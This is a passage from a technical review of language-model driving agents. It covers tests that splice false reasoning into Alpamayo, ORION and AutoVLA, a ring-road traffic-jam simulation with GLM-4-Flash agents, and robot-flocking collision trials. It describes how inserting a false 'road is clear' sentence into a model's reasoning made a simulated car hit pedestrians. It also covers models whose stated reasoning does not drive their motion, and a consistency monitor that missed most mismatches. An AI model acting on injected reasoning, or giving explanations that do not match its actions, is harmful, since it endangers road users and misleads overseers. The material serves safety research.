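2. The model writes its own reasoning. The images, the motion history and the random numbers stay fixed from here on.
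3. They cut out the reasoning and insert a sentence in the same style, for example an instruction to stop for a stationary car in the lane.
4. The backbone processes the new sentence token by token, which leaves the same stored calculations as if the model had written it.
5. The action generator produces a path from the unchanged images and the new text. Nguyen and colleagues measure how much the forward distance changes.
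6. As a control, they take out the model's own sentence and put it back. They call this a self-splice. If the path changes, the procedure itself is moving the car, and the other results mean nothing.

The self-splice changed Alpamayo's path by exactly zero and ORION's by less than 2 mm. These are the average changes in the planned forward distance for the other insertions, at 2 s for Alpamayo and 3 s for ORION:

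| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5 (m) | Alpamayo R1 (m) | ORION (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 | +0.051 | +0.172 |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.346 | −0.043 | +0.187 |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.391 | −0.066 | not tested |
| Stop for a red light | not tested | not tested | +0.220 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded in the right direction each time. The changes look small, but they add up because the vehicle replans continually. After 5.9 s of driving with the false sentence about a stationary car, the vehicle had covered 20.1 m less than it would have without that sentence.

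ORION's motion matched its text more closely than any other model's did, yet ORION planned to go further when the text called for a stop. The text does affect its motion, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written before braking on its own and inserted it throughout a run, which shortened the path by 0.43 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 m, and the word "depicts", repeated 150 times in each answer, shortened it by 3.7 m.

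NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real camera images. CARLA's artificial images probably weaken their vision, which would give the text more influence than it has on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits.

Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on recordings of real driving, with AutoVLA as a fourth model. They removed the reasoning, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision it contained. To change the decision, they swapped in one from another scene, had a language model rewrite it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for instance), or negated it with a template.

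Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. If a negated decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the score is 0.6 m. The last column below gives the change when they blanked the cameras, as a yardstick. All values are average distances between the original and the new path, in metres:

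| Model and data | Text removed | Filler | Borrowed decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
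| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The motion of AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether the model had its usual kind of text than on the decision in that text. AutoVLA is therefore a second model whose motion matches its text well but mostly does not depend on what the text means. AutoVLA also shows that this disconnect can arise without a separate action generator.

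Alpamayo R1, which had shifted slightly in the right direction for every sentence inserted in CARLA, responded strongly here to only one of the three changed decisions. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to all three. Manalu and colleagues nevertheless call the coupling weak, because the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong. Their results are more similar than these descriptions, since both studies found shifts of roughly half a metre. Nguyen and colleagues compared the shift with the normal variation between planning steps and let it build up over several seconds of driving, whereas Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of losing all vision, which is a severe standard.

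Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning (the first number in its row) moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while contradicting it moved the path by half a metre or more. One plausible explanation is that the text usually repeats what the action generator already gets from the images, so it matters mainly when the two conflict.

Reasoning text can have much more control over the output when the output is a decision in words. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning while leaving the images and instructions unchanged, and the model's score on navigation decisions (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. A further test suggested that the model was following the conclusion of the inserted reasoning, not just copying words such as "right". In path generation, though, the same kind of replacement raised the average error only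 from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. Evidence that reasoning controls a model's choice of action is therefore weak evidence that it controls the movement.

### Whether coupling makes the car safer

A match between text and motion, a causal effect of text on motion and a safety benefit are separate findings. ORION's text matches its motion, but the meaning of the text has no causal effect on the motion. In Alpamayo 1.5, the text has some effect on the motion even where the two match poorly. Establishing a safety benefit requires comparing how well the car drives.

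*Alpamayo-R1* argues for coupling a vehicle's reasoning directly to its path, so that the model can consider alternatives in words before it commits to one, people can check its reasons, and training can reward good reasoning. NVIDIA first trained the model on sentences that link one clear decision to causes visible at the time. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training reinforces those that score higher. The score measured reasoning quality (as judged by another model), consistency between reasoning and action, and path quality. Reinforcement learning raised reasoning quality by 45% and consistency by 37%.

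The full model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that only predicted paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. This is the best evidence that reasoning helps, but it compares whole trained models. The benefit could come from what the network learned while being trained to produce explanations, rather than from the text it writes while driving. The small effect of removing Alpamayo 1.5's text supports this explanation, although the 11.8% result for R1 counts against it.

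The consistency reward may also have been fairly crude. Yu and colleagues used NVIDIA's description to rebuild the check, which converts the text and the path into labels such as "decelerate" or "turn left" and requires them to match. When they used their version as a monitor, it caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches that people had identified, though it may differ from the original. It is also unclear how much of the coupling in Alpamayo 1.5 comes from reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues report that 1.5 had this training and the released R1 model did not, and they treat it as the only difference. But Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger backbone and more training data for 1.5.

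Better driving after reinforcement learning does not imply better reasoning. Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo models from before and after this training. An annotator judged whether the two models' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which model's path was closer to the expert driver's. The later model often had the better path even when its reasoning had not changed or had become worse. Its sideways error improved most reliably when its reasoning was also better, so reasoning and driving were weakly linked. The study had only one annotator and several small categories, so it supports few conclusions beyond these.

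To address this, Foutter and colleagues reward the model at each step, using a trained critic called Pinocchio. The critic judges whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Training with this reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on path error alone, with competitive driving performance. On edited images of rare situations, the model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass all these checks and still compute its path by a process other than its stated reasoning.

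Paths that agree with the stated reasoning seem to be safer. Among Yu and colleagues' 100 pairs with reliable text, the path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 where it disagreed with the text and in 2 of the 74 where it agreed. The size of the difference is uncertain because only nine paths were unsafe. A difficult scene might also cause both the disagreement and the unsafe path, in which case forcing the path to agree with the text would not necessarily remove the danger.

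The two consistent but unsafe paths show that coupling a car's motion to its stated reasoning does not guarantee safety. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 more were consistent with their text. In all seven cases, the reasoning was accurate and the manoeuvre acceptable, but the car's planned path made it dangerous. An instruction to nudge left does not specify how many centimetres of clearance to leave, just as "put the towel on the counter" did not specify how far from the oven to put it.

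When a vehicle's motion follows its stated reasoning, an otherwise harmless error in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on a simulated road and kept inserting the false statement that the road was clear into the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5. Without the insertion, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane, presumably because the visual signal outweighed the text. The simulator's unfamiliar images may have made these crashes more likely than they would be on a real road.

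The researchers wrote the false sentences in these tests, but models also produce false reasoning themselves. The unreliable sentences that Yu and colleagues found include a plan to nudge left and overtake while a car was coming the other way. A faithful model would carry out that plan, and its text would accurately explain the crash. ORION would be less likely to act on such a mistake, but its text can't be used to explain what it does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false reasoning before it reaches the action generator, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical decisions.

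## Testing a group on a shared road: the 22-car ring experiment

All the driving tests so far involved one car at a time. Whether a group of cars jams depends on how each driver's reactions affect the drivers behind, so testing for jams requires a road full of cars, and the simplest such road is a ring.

In 2008 a Japanese team led by the physicist Yuki Sugiyama asked 22 people to drive round a 230 m circular track at a steady 30 km/h, with nothing on the track to hold them up. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave of braking formed and travelled backwards round the ring. The wave forced some cars almost to a stop, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* in the maths magazine Plus. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues report in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009)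 that the jam appeared roughly ten minutes after the start.

### Twenty-two agents on the same track

In a preprint from August 2026, Qi and Guan repeated that experiment in simulation, with GLM-4-Flash agents in place of the human drivers. Every half second, each agent could change its car's target speed by up to 2 m/s in either direction. It could see the brake light of the car ahead but could not communicate with the other agents.

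The cars started evenly spaced, all at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) except one, which started slower. Stop-and-go waves formed within 30 to 50 seconds. In a check where all 22 cars started at the same speed, the waves in the last 90 seconds of the five-minute run were just as strong.

Qi and Guan measure the waves by speed variation, the standard deviation of speed over all cars and all moments of a run. It averaged 2.12 m/s for the language-model fleet and was below 0.001 m/s for 22 conventional simulated cars. The average speed was 5.44 m/s for the language-model fleet and 7.81 m/s for the conventional cars, so traffic flow round the same track was about 30% lower with language models.

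The waves resembled those produced by human drivers. They travelled backwards at about 19 km/h, compared with about 20 km/h in the 2008 experiment, but they formed sooner and at a lower density. Qi and Guan estimate that jams appear at 50 to 60 cars per kilometre with their agents, compared with 80 to 90 in later experiments with human drivers.

Each simulated car slowed down and sped up again about every 22 s, which a single wave is enough to explain. The cars drove forwards at 5.4 m/s and the wave moved towards them at 5.2 m/s, so each car would meet it every 230 / 10.6 ≈ 22 s on the 230 m ring. Qi and Guan instead infer that two waves were circulating, because a wave takes 44 s to complete a lap.

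### The formula behind the conventional cars

The conventional cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d / s)²]

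d = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

The term (v / v₀)⁴ reduces the acceleration as the car approaches its desired speed. The term (d / s)² makes the car brake when the actual gap s is small compared with the desired gap d, which grows with speed and with the closing speed. The other symbols are fixed settings. The table compares the ring study's values with the motorway values that Treiber, Kesting and Helbing use in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*:

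| Setting | Meaning | Qi and Guan | Treiber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed | 8.33 m/s | 35.6 m/s |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| T | Time gap to the car ahead | 0.3 s | 1.1 s |
| s₀ | Minimum gap | 0.5 m | 2 m |

For example, a car on the ring might be travelling at 8.3 m/s, 5.01 m behind the next car and closing at 0.30 m/s. With the ring study's settings, the desired gap is 0.5 + 2.49 + 0.45 = 3.44 m. The acceleration is 3 × (1 − 0.986 − 0.473) ≈ −1.4 m/s², so the car brakes moderately.

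Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* that the formula prevents collisions as long as a car never has to brake harder than it physically can. Traffic waves can still form, and researchers often use the formula to simulate them.

### How a small slowdown becomes a wave

Engineers use the term "string stability" for the collective stability of a line of cars. The hospital carts were string unstable because their slowdowns grew from one cart to the next. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) distinguishes string instability from local instability, in which a single car's speed and gap never settle. It simulates seven cars that are string unstable but not locally unstable.

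On the ring, a wave can grow like this:

1. A car slows down slightly.
2. The driver behind reacts late and, in the meantime, gets too close.
3. To reopen the gap, that driver has to go slower than the car ahead for a while, so the second dip in speed is deeper than the first.
4. The next driver faces a bigger slowdown and repeats the mistake on a larger scale.
5. Eventually a car almost stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam one by one while others join at the back, so the jam moves backwards.

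Whether the dip grows depends on how strongly drivers respond to different things. Suppose a driver slows by A m/s² for each 1 m/s of their own excess speed, by B m/s² for each 1 m/s of closing speed, and by C m/s² for each metre of missing gap. With no delay and very small disturbances, the line is string stable if

A² / 2 + A × B > C

A driver who responds to the gap but barely to speed therefore tends to create waves. For the conventional cars on the ring, Qi and Guan calculate A = 1.25, B = 0.69 and C = 0.23. The left side of the stability condition is 1.64, far above 0.23, so the line is very stable.

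The conventional fleet's stability depends on its settings. If the same 22 cars kept the desired speed of 8.33 m/s but otherwise used Treiber and colleagues' values, they would settle at about 3.5 m/s. A would be 0.40, B 0.47 and C 0.32, and the left side of the condition would be 0.27, making the fleet slightly unstable.

The ring study's conventional cars are probably so stable because of their high maximum acceleration. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) found that, in a related formula, raising either the maximum acceleration or the time gap improves string stability. The ring study's time gap is very short, at 0.3 s, but its maximum acceleration of 3.0 m/s² is three times the usual value. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to human drivers on American freeways and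 got a time gap of 1.18 s and a maximum acceleration of 0.57 m/s². These values are rough because the model fitted the data badly, but they are far from the ring study's.

Gunter and colleagues showed in road tests that commercial cruise control can be unstable too. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) gives an example in which one controller is string unstable with a time gap of 0.75 s and string stable with 3.2 s. With the longer gap, fewer cars per hour can use the road.

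The comparison between 2.12 m/s and less than 0.001 m/s therefore uses unusually stable conventional cars as its baseline, so it does not show that language models drive worse than conventional controllers in general.

### Three cars in nearly the same position

Car 3's decision to speed up, the example from the start of the report, came ten seconds into one run. Cars 1 and 2, just ahead of it, were also travelling at 8.3 m/s with similar gaps. The last column of this table is calculated from the Intelligent Driver Model with the ring study's settings:

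| Car | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Agent's conclusion | Change in target speed (m/s) | Requested acceleration (m/s²) | Conventional acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 0.06 | Slow slightly to match the car ahead and keep a comfortable gap | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 5.21 | 0.43 | Slow slightly to match the car ahead and keep a comfortable gap | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
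| 3 | 5.01 | 0.30 | Speed up slightly to reach the target speed and keep a safe gap | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.4 |

All three agents cited the gap, and none of their conclusions sounds reckless. But car 3 was directly behind car 2, and if both cars carried out their commands in full, car 3's closing speed would rise from 0.3 to 0.9 m/s within half a second. The conventional formula would have slowed all three cars, and by more than either of the cautious agents did.

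Qi and Guan searched one run for similar disagreements, in which two cars' gaps differed by at most 0.5 m and their closing speeds by at most 0.3 m/s, but their agents chose opposite changes in speed. At least one such pair occurred in 107 of 600 decision cycles (17.8%).

The 17.8% figure is hard to interpret. It counts a cycle if even one pair of cars disagrees, and 22 cars form 231 pairs in each cycle. The matching also ignores the cars' own speeds. Even with equal gaps, it can be sensible for a car at 3 m/s to speed up and one at 8 m/s to slow down. The three cars in the table had the same speed, so they are better evidence of inconsistency than the 17.8% figure.

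The agents' target speeds almost always matched their stated decisions. Across three runs and 39,600 decisions, agents left their target speed unchanged in 17,552 of the 17,553 cases where they decided to keep steady, and they nearly always changed it when they decided to adjust. This is a weak test of whether reasoning controls action, because the model wrote the decision and the target speed in the same answer. Still, the runs give no sign that the jams came from a mismatch between text and command of the kind found in ORION.

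### What the controls rule out

Qi and Guan next tried to produce the same waves without language models, and then varied the language model's randomness. All the runs in this table had 22 cars:

| Fleet | Change | Speed variation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | None | 2.12 |
| Conventional | None | < 0.001 |
| Conventional | White noise: a new random acceleration at every 0.1 s step | 0.157 |
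| Conventional | Coloured noise: random acceleration that persists for about 0.5 s | 0.366 |
| Conventional | Varied parameters: time gaps of 0.3 to 0.7 s, minimum gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 m | < 0.001 |
| Conventional | Delay: each car reacts 0.5 s late | < 0.001 |
| Optimal-velocity model | A different formula, in which the gap alone sets the preferred speed (worst run) | 0.035 |
| Language models | Temperature, which sets the randomness of the model's output, from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.97 to 2.18 |

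The noise controls are convincing evidence that random disturbances cannot produce the waves in a fleet of these very stable conventional cars. In one run, when the agents' adjustments first differed, their spread was 0.08 m/s, equivalent to 0.16 m/s² of requested acceleration. The white noise was several times stronger, at 0.9 m/s², and still produced only small fluctuations. Speed variation grew in proportion to the noise, so by extrapolation the noise would have to reach about 12 m/s² to match the variation seen with the language models.

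The exact baseline figure is a little doubtful. Qi and Guan write that every car in the study received background noise of 0.2 m/s², which by their own scaling should give a variation of about 0.035 m/s, but the reported figure is less than 0.001. Presumably the baseline runs left the noise out. Both figures are far smaller than 2.12.

The varied parameters show that differences between drivers are not enough either. Those cars drove more slowly on average, at 6.80 m/s, because some were set to keep longer gaps, but they all settled at a constant speed.

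The controls for ordinary instability are weaker. In the delay test, Qi and Guan also changed the time gap and the minimum gap, and they acknowledge that the larger minimum gap makes the traffic more stable. A further test with the original settings also produced no waves, so a half-second delay does not destabilise this version of the formula. In the optimal-velocity test, they chose one setting to make the model unstable, but it was stable without a delay and became slightly unstable in only one of three runs with a delay. Neither test shows how a clearly unstable fleet would behave, although such fleets are easy to simulate. With the settings in *System-size dependence of a jam-absorption driving strategy to remove traffic jam* (2021), a variant of the Intelligent Driver Model is string unstable at every speed below the desired one, and a slight slowdown on a hill is enough to cause a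 jam.

### Qi and Guan's explanation

After these controls, Qi and Guan conclude that they have found a new mechanism, which they call Sustained Heterogeneity. It starts with small differences between the agents' choices. In the run they traced in detail, cars began to deviate from the starting speed by 0.05 to 0.16 m/s after 0.1 to 2.8 s. These differences reduced the smallest gap between cars from 5.83 m to 4.35 m. At 5.4 s, one car braked hard (2.32 m/s²), and the cars behind it braked in turn. The agents make new choices every half-second, so the disturbance never stops.

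Qi and Guan attribute the hard braking to the Intelligent Driver Model inside each car's safety layer. This does not quite fit their description of the software, in which the model takes over only when the gap is below 2.5 m. So it is unclear which component braked, and how a drift turns into a wave is the least certain part of the explanation. The safety layer does not seem to be the only cause of the waves, since they persisted when Qi and Guan weakened it.

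None of the 22 cars kept the same overall tendency to speed up or slow down across five runs. The differences between the cars came from individual calls to the model, and then from the different situations those calls created. Screening out "aggressive" agents before deployment would not help, because no agent was consistently aggressive.

### How many language-model cars it takes

Real roads would contain a mixture of vehicles, so Qi and Guan also varied the LLM share, the fraction of cars that language models control. The critical LLM share is the share at which traffic switches from free flow to congestion, which they estimate by fitting a curve to the average speeds. They repeated this with different numbers of cars on the same 230 m track:

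| Cars on the ring | Cars per km | Starting gap (m) | Critical LLM share | Agents at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.5 | 18.5 | None found | None |
| 14 | 60.9 | 11.9 | 0.79 | 11 |
| 18 | 78.3 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 22 | 95.7 | 5.95 | 0.23 | 5 |

With ten cars on the ring, traffic kept moving at 8.22 m/s even when language-model agents drove every car, because the gaps were long enough that small errors rarely forced a car to brake. At the highest density, language models in fewer than a quarter of the cars were enough to jam the ring.

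Near the transition, chance largely determined whether traffic jammed. With 5 agents among 22 cars, 6 of 11 runs jammed and 5 stayed in free flow, although the runs differed only in their random numbers. With 4 agents, 3 of 10 runs jammed, and with 6 agents, all 10 did. An assessor who ran the five-agent case once could easily see smooth traffic and approve it. Even if the assessor ran it three times, all three runs would stay smooth about 9% of the time.

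This also means that the critical share is not a safe limit. Qi and Guan suggest ceilings of about 80% at 60.9 cars per kilometre and 50% at 78.3, but traffic had already jammed at those shares. The highest shares at which it still flowed freely were 64% and 33%. At the highest density, almost a third of the runs with 4 agents jammed, even though 4 agents are below the critical share.

To explain the trend, Qi and Guan propose that the critical share is proportional to

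g / (σ × τ × n)

Here g is how much gap the cars can lose before they have to brake hard, σ is the initial spread in target speeds, τ is the time over which errors build up and n is the number of cars. With g = 3.0 m, σ = 0.06 m/s and n = 22, a τ of 9.9 s reproduces the observed share of 0.23. At the other densities, the same τ gives 0.5 for 18 cars, which matches, and 2.6 for 10 cars, which correctly implies no transition because a share cannot exceed 1. For 14 cars it gives 1.1, which wrongly implies that the cars would not jam. Qi and Guan present the formula only as a guide to what matters. It also adds up the agents' errors as though they were all in the same direction, when errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

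A larger ring was more stable. With 44 cars on a 460 m track, at the same density, none of the 12 runs (three at each of four shares) became fully congested. At a share of 0.27, where all ten runs on the small ring had jammed, two runs flowed freely and the third was between free flow and full congestion. Speed variation was 0.75 to 1.12 m/s, so disturbances still occurred but were weaker.

Qi and Guan explain that a wave passes more conventional cars on each lap, which damp it. But it also passes twice as many agents, so this explanation is incomplete. Another possibility is that 300 s gave the wave time for only half as many laps. Whatever the reason, the share of 0.23 comes from one small ring and cannot simply be applied to a city street. The larger test also stopped at a share of 0.27, so it does not show whether a full fleet of agents would jam on the larger ring.

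### An ordinary explanation that remains open

The experiment's most serious weakness is that no control responds to traffic the way the language model does. If the agents, on average, respond too weakly to speed and too strongly to the gap to the car ahead, they would be string unstable in the ordinary sense, and any tiny disturbance would grow into a wave. Differences between agents would start the wave, but the instability would be its cause.

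The prompt makes this plausible. It describes a relaxed driver who aims for roughly 30 km/h, with "precision is not required", and who is comfortable with any gap that does not feel too close. The driver notices the brake light ahead but does not always brake hard. These instructions favour small values of A and B. A driver with A = 0.2, B = 0.3 and C = 0.1 would be string unstable, because 0.02 + 0.06 is less than 0.1. These values are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

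The software also slows the response. Treiber and colleagues found that updating a car's acceleration only every 2 s has about the same effect as a reaction time of 1 s, so a half-second cycle may act like a delay of roughly a quarter of a second. The agents' cars, unlike the conventional ones, also have a limiter that restricts how quickly their acceleration can change in normal driving. The average speed adjustment of 1.2 m/s corresponds to an acceleration of 2.4 m/s², which takes 0.6 s to reach, so the next decision is due before the car gets there.

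Several of the results look like ordinary string instability:

- Changing the temperature barely changed the waves. In an unstable line, a small disturbance and a large one grow to about the same size, because the final size depends on how the drivers respond and on the physical limits.
- In one run, the agents' choices differed by only 0.004 m/s during the first two seconds, and the ring still jammed. Qi and Guan use this run to argue that lasting differences between agents are unnecessary, but it also suggests that hardly any difference is needed.
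- The final speed variation was at least 14 times the initial spread in target speeds. Qi and Guan take this amplification as evidence for their mechanism, but growth from a small disturbance is also what string instability means.

The mixed fleets fit this explanation less well. Qi and Guan estimate that each conventional car passes on 18% of a slowdown, but putting their coefficients into the standard formula gives about 53% for the 22 s cycle that each car goes through. With 5 agents among 22 cars, an average of 3.4 conventional cars lie between one agent and the next, and at the 53% rate they would pass on about a tenth of a slowdown. To keep a wave going by amplification alone, each agent would have to enlarge it about ninefold, which seems a lot. Conventional cars may damp slowdowns less in slow traffic, but nobody has measured this. If they don't, the fresh disturbances that Qi and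 Guan emphasise probably matter in mixed traffic, even if a fleet made up entirely of agents would jam without them.

Two experiments could help to settle this. In the first, which Qi and Guan mention but have not run, all the agents would share one target speed. If the waves disappeared, differences between the agents would be a more likely cause. The second would use a fixed rule, fitted to the 39,600 logged decisions, that gives the average adjustment for each combination of speed, gap and closing speed. Cars would follow that rule in the same software, with no randomness beyond a tiny initial push. If they jammed, the cause would be ordinary string instability. This second experiment would take little computing because it needs no calls to a language model.

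### What the experiment says about safe reasoning

Qi and Guan conclude from their results that agents can reason about safety at every step and still produce collective instability, and that stability must therefore be enforced in the dynamics layer.

The first claim holds whatever caused the waves, if "reason about safety" means only that the agents considered gaps, speeds and trends before acting. The prompt told them to ask themselves whether the situation was safe, so this was to be expected. Nobody scored whether their answers were right, and the example of car 3 suggests that some were not. The prompt also asked for a casual style of driving that a traffic engineer would not recommend. The experiment therefore shows that a jam can form among agents that write about safety, but not whether one can form among agents that reason well about traffic.

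The choice of prompt matters even more because the waves were partly a design goal. Qi and Guan list reproducing the 2008 result as the first constraint on their agents. Their prompt comes from version 8.4 of the system, and they do not report whether earlier versions produced smooth traffic. They also set the safety layer's thresholds by hand.

Every result comes from one model, GLM-4-Flash, and one Chinese prompt. Qi and Guan expect other models to show the same trend with density, but say the critical shares apply only to GLM-4-Flash. A stronger model might respond more consistently, but its responses might also be consistently unstable. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply, and Qi and Guan plan to release their code only when the paper is formally published.

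The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Qi and Guan did not test the alternatives. A prompt that told each agent to match the speed of the car ahead before adjusting the gap might damp the waves, although it could not guarantee that every answer would comply. More information might also help. Treiber and colleagues simulated 100 cars whose drivers considered several cars ahead and anticipated how the traffic would move, and the lines stayed string stable with reaction times of up to 1.5 s. The agents on the ring could see only one car ahead and could not tell each other what they were about to do. Qi and Guan suspect that letting the agents coordinate, for example behind an agreed leader, would weaken the waves.

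## Testing agents that communicate: flocking robots, cooperating vehicles and lost constraints

The agents on the ring road could not talk to each other, and each set its car's speed directly. Either of these conditions could have contributed to the jams. An obvious remedy is to let the agents agree on a plan before they act. Another is to give the model a less direct role and leave the motion to conventional software.

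### Agreeing on roles and adjusting a formula

Yao, Da and colleagues (2024), in *CoMAL*, combined both remedies on a simulated ring of the same size, with 22 cars on 230 m. Language models controlled 1, 3 or 11 of the cars. The others stood in for human drivers and followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The agents worked like this:

1. They took turns posting to a shared message pool until they had settled on a strategy and each had a role, such as leader or follower.
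2. Each agent received a written description of the traffic and stored advice for that type of road, some of it written by the researchers.
3. It reasoned through its role, the scene and the motion it wanted, then set the desired speed, maximum acceleration and minimum gap in its own copy of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that drove the car.

Without agents, the speed variation was 0.79 m/s. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, it fell to 0.29 m/s with one agent, 0.26 with three and 0.31 with eleven. The traffic became smoother, but its average speed stayed between 2.85 and 2.88 m/s.

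In the ring experiment, car 3's agent chose to speed up while closing on the car ahead. If the agent had instead raised the desired speed in the Intelligent Driver Model by the same 0.5 m/s, with the ring study's other settings, the formula would still have accounted for the short gap and limited the effect of the poor decision. The car would have braked at about 0.8 m/s², rather than the 1.4 m/s² it would have reached without the agent's change.

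The formula does not protect completely, because the agents can change settings that affect string stability. The line of cars on the ring was slightly unstable with Treiber and colleagues' motorway settings and a lower desired speed. By the same condition, raising the maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s² would make it stable. An agent that preferred gentle acceleration for safety or comfort could therefore make its car amplify slowdowns.

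Qi and Guan's ring jammed with far fewer agents than Yao and colleagues used in one of their tests, where half the cars had them. This doesn't establish that communication and indirect control cured the jams, because the two experiments differ in almost every other way. Yao and colleagues told their agents to smooth the traffic and advised them how to do it, whereas Qi and Guan asked for a relaxed human style. Yao and colleagues also placed their agents among unstable conventional cars, which the agents calmed, whereas the conventional cars that Qi and Guan's agents disturbed were very stable. Yao and colleagues never tested a ring with only language-model cars, and they report neither collisions nor the variation between repeated runs.

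Nobody appears to have published the controlled comparison that Qi and Guan leave to future work. It would need four fleets, one for each combination of messages or no messages and direct or indirect control, all with the same model, instructions and surrounding cars.

Yao and colleagues did test the effect of communication on two other roads, a figure of eight and a motorway merge:

| Fleet | Average speed, figure of eight (m/s) | Average speed, merge (m/s) |
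|---|---|---|
| No agents | 5.61 | 6.40 |
| Agents without discussion | 5.18 | 6.88 |
| Agents with discussion | 6.47 | 7.40 |

Discussion between agents helped on both roads. On the figure of eight, using agents that could not talk was worse than using none, even though the formula still controlled their acceleration. Yao and colleagues explain that the silent agents all adopted nearly the same strategy and got in each other's way. On the ring road, Qi and Guan had instead blamed differences between agents. Whether agents make similar or different choices, safety depends on whether those choices are compatible.

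The effect of discussion also depends on the model. With the small Qwen-7B, average speed on the figure of eight fell from 5.60 m/s when one car had an agent to 4.80 m/s when all fourteen did.

### Ten robots forming a circle

Robots that move freely in two dimensions have more ways to collide than cars in a single lane. In *LLM-Flock*, Li and Zhou (2025) gave each robot in a team its own language model and asked the team to form a shape, such as a circle, without a central controller.

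Each robot's model first writes a plan with a position for every robot, so a team of ten starts with ten plans. To settle on one, each robot calculates its influence, which is the number of robots within radio range divided by the size of the team. The robots then exchange plans. If a robot's most influential neighbour has more influence than it does, the robot adopts that neighbour's plan and takes the nearest free position in it. The robots repeat this as they move, so the plans of well-connected robots spread.

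In the simulations, teams with this procedure formed even triangles, squares and circles. Without it, robots kept to their own plans and ended up scattered or bunched together. But the procedure selects a plan by how well connected the robot proposing it is, regardless of the plan's quality, so a bad plan from a central robot can spread as easily as a good one. If all the robots are within range of each other, they have equal influence and none of them switches plans.

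Agreement on the final shape does not prevent collisions on the way there. At each step, the model chooses the robot's next position, and its instructions tell it to consider collisions and give way to robots with further to go. Li and Zhou tested this reasoning alone, then added a program that checks the geometry:

1. The program flags two robots if their next positions, or their straight paths to those positions, would be within the safe distance of 3 units.
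2. The robot closer to its goal must give way. Its model receives a description of the conflict and proposes another position.
3. After three failed attempts, that robot stays where it is for the round.

With ten robots forming a circle, the results were:

| Model | Trials with a collision, reasoning alone | Trials with a collision, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
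| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Li and Zhou report 4, 4 and 6 "collisions" in their text, but in their table's caption they describe these figures as the number of trials with collisions. If the caption is right, some trials may have included several. Either way, agents using three capable models still collided often, even though they had clear instructions to avoid collisions and information about their neighbours' positions and goals.

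### What no collisions in ten trials can show

If each trial independently has a probability p of a collision, the chance of no collisions in ten trials is (1 − p)¹⁰. This is about 5% when p = 0.26, so ten trials without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

If all three models have the same collision rate, pooling their results gives no collisions in 30 trials and lowers the upper limit on that rate to about 9.5%. At that limit, a team that formed a circle twenty times a day would have a collision about twice a day. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't show that.

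The evidence that the check helps is much stronger. The collision count fell from 14 in 30 trials to none in 30, which would be extremely unlikely if the check had no effect. But the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the other two models could easily be chance.

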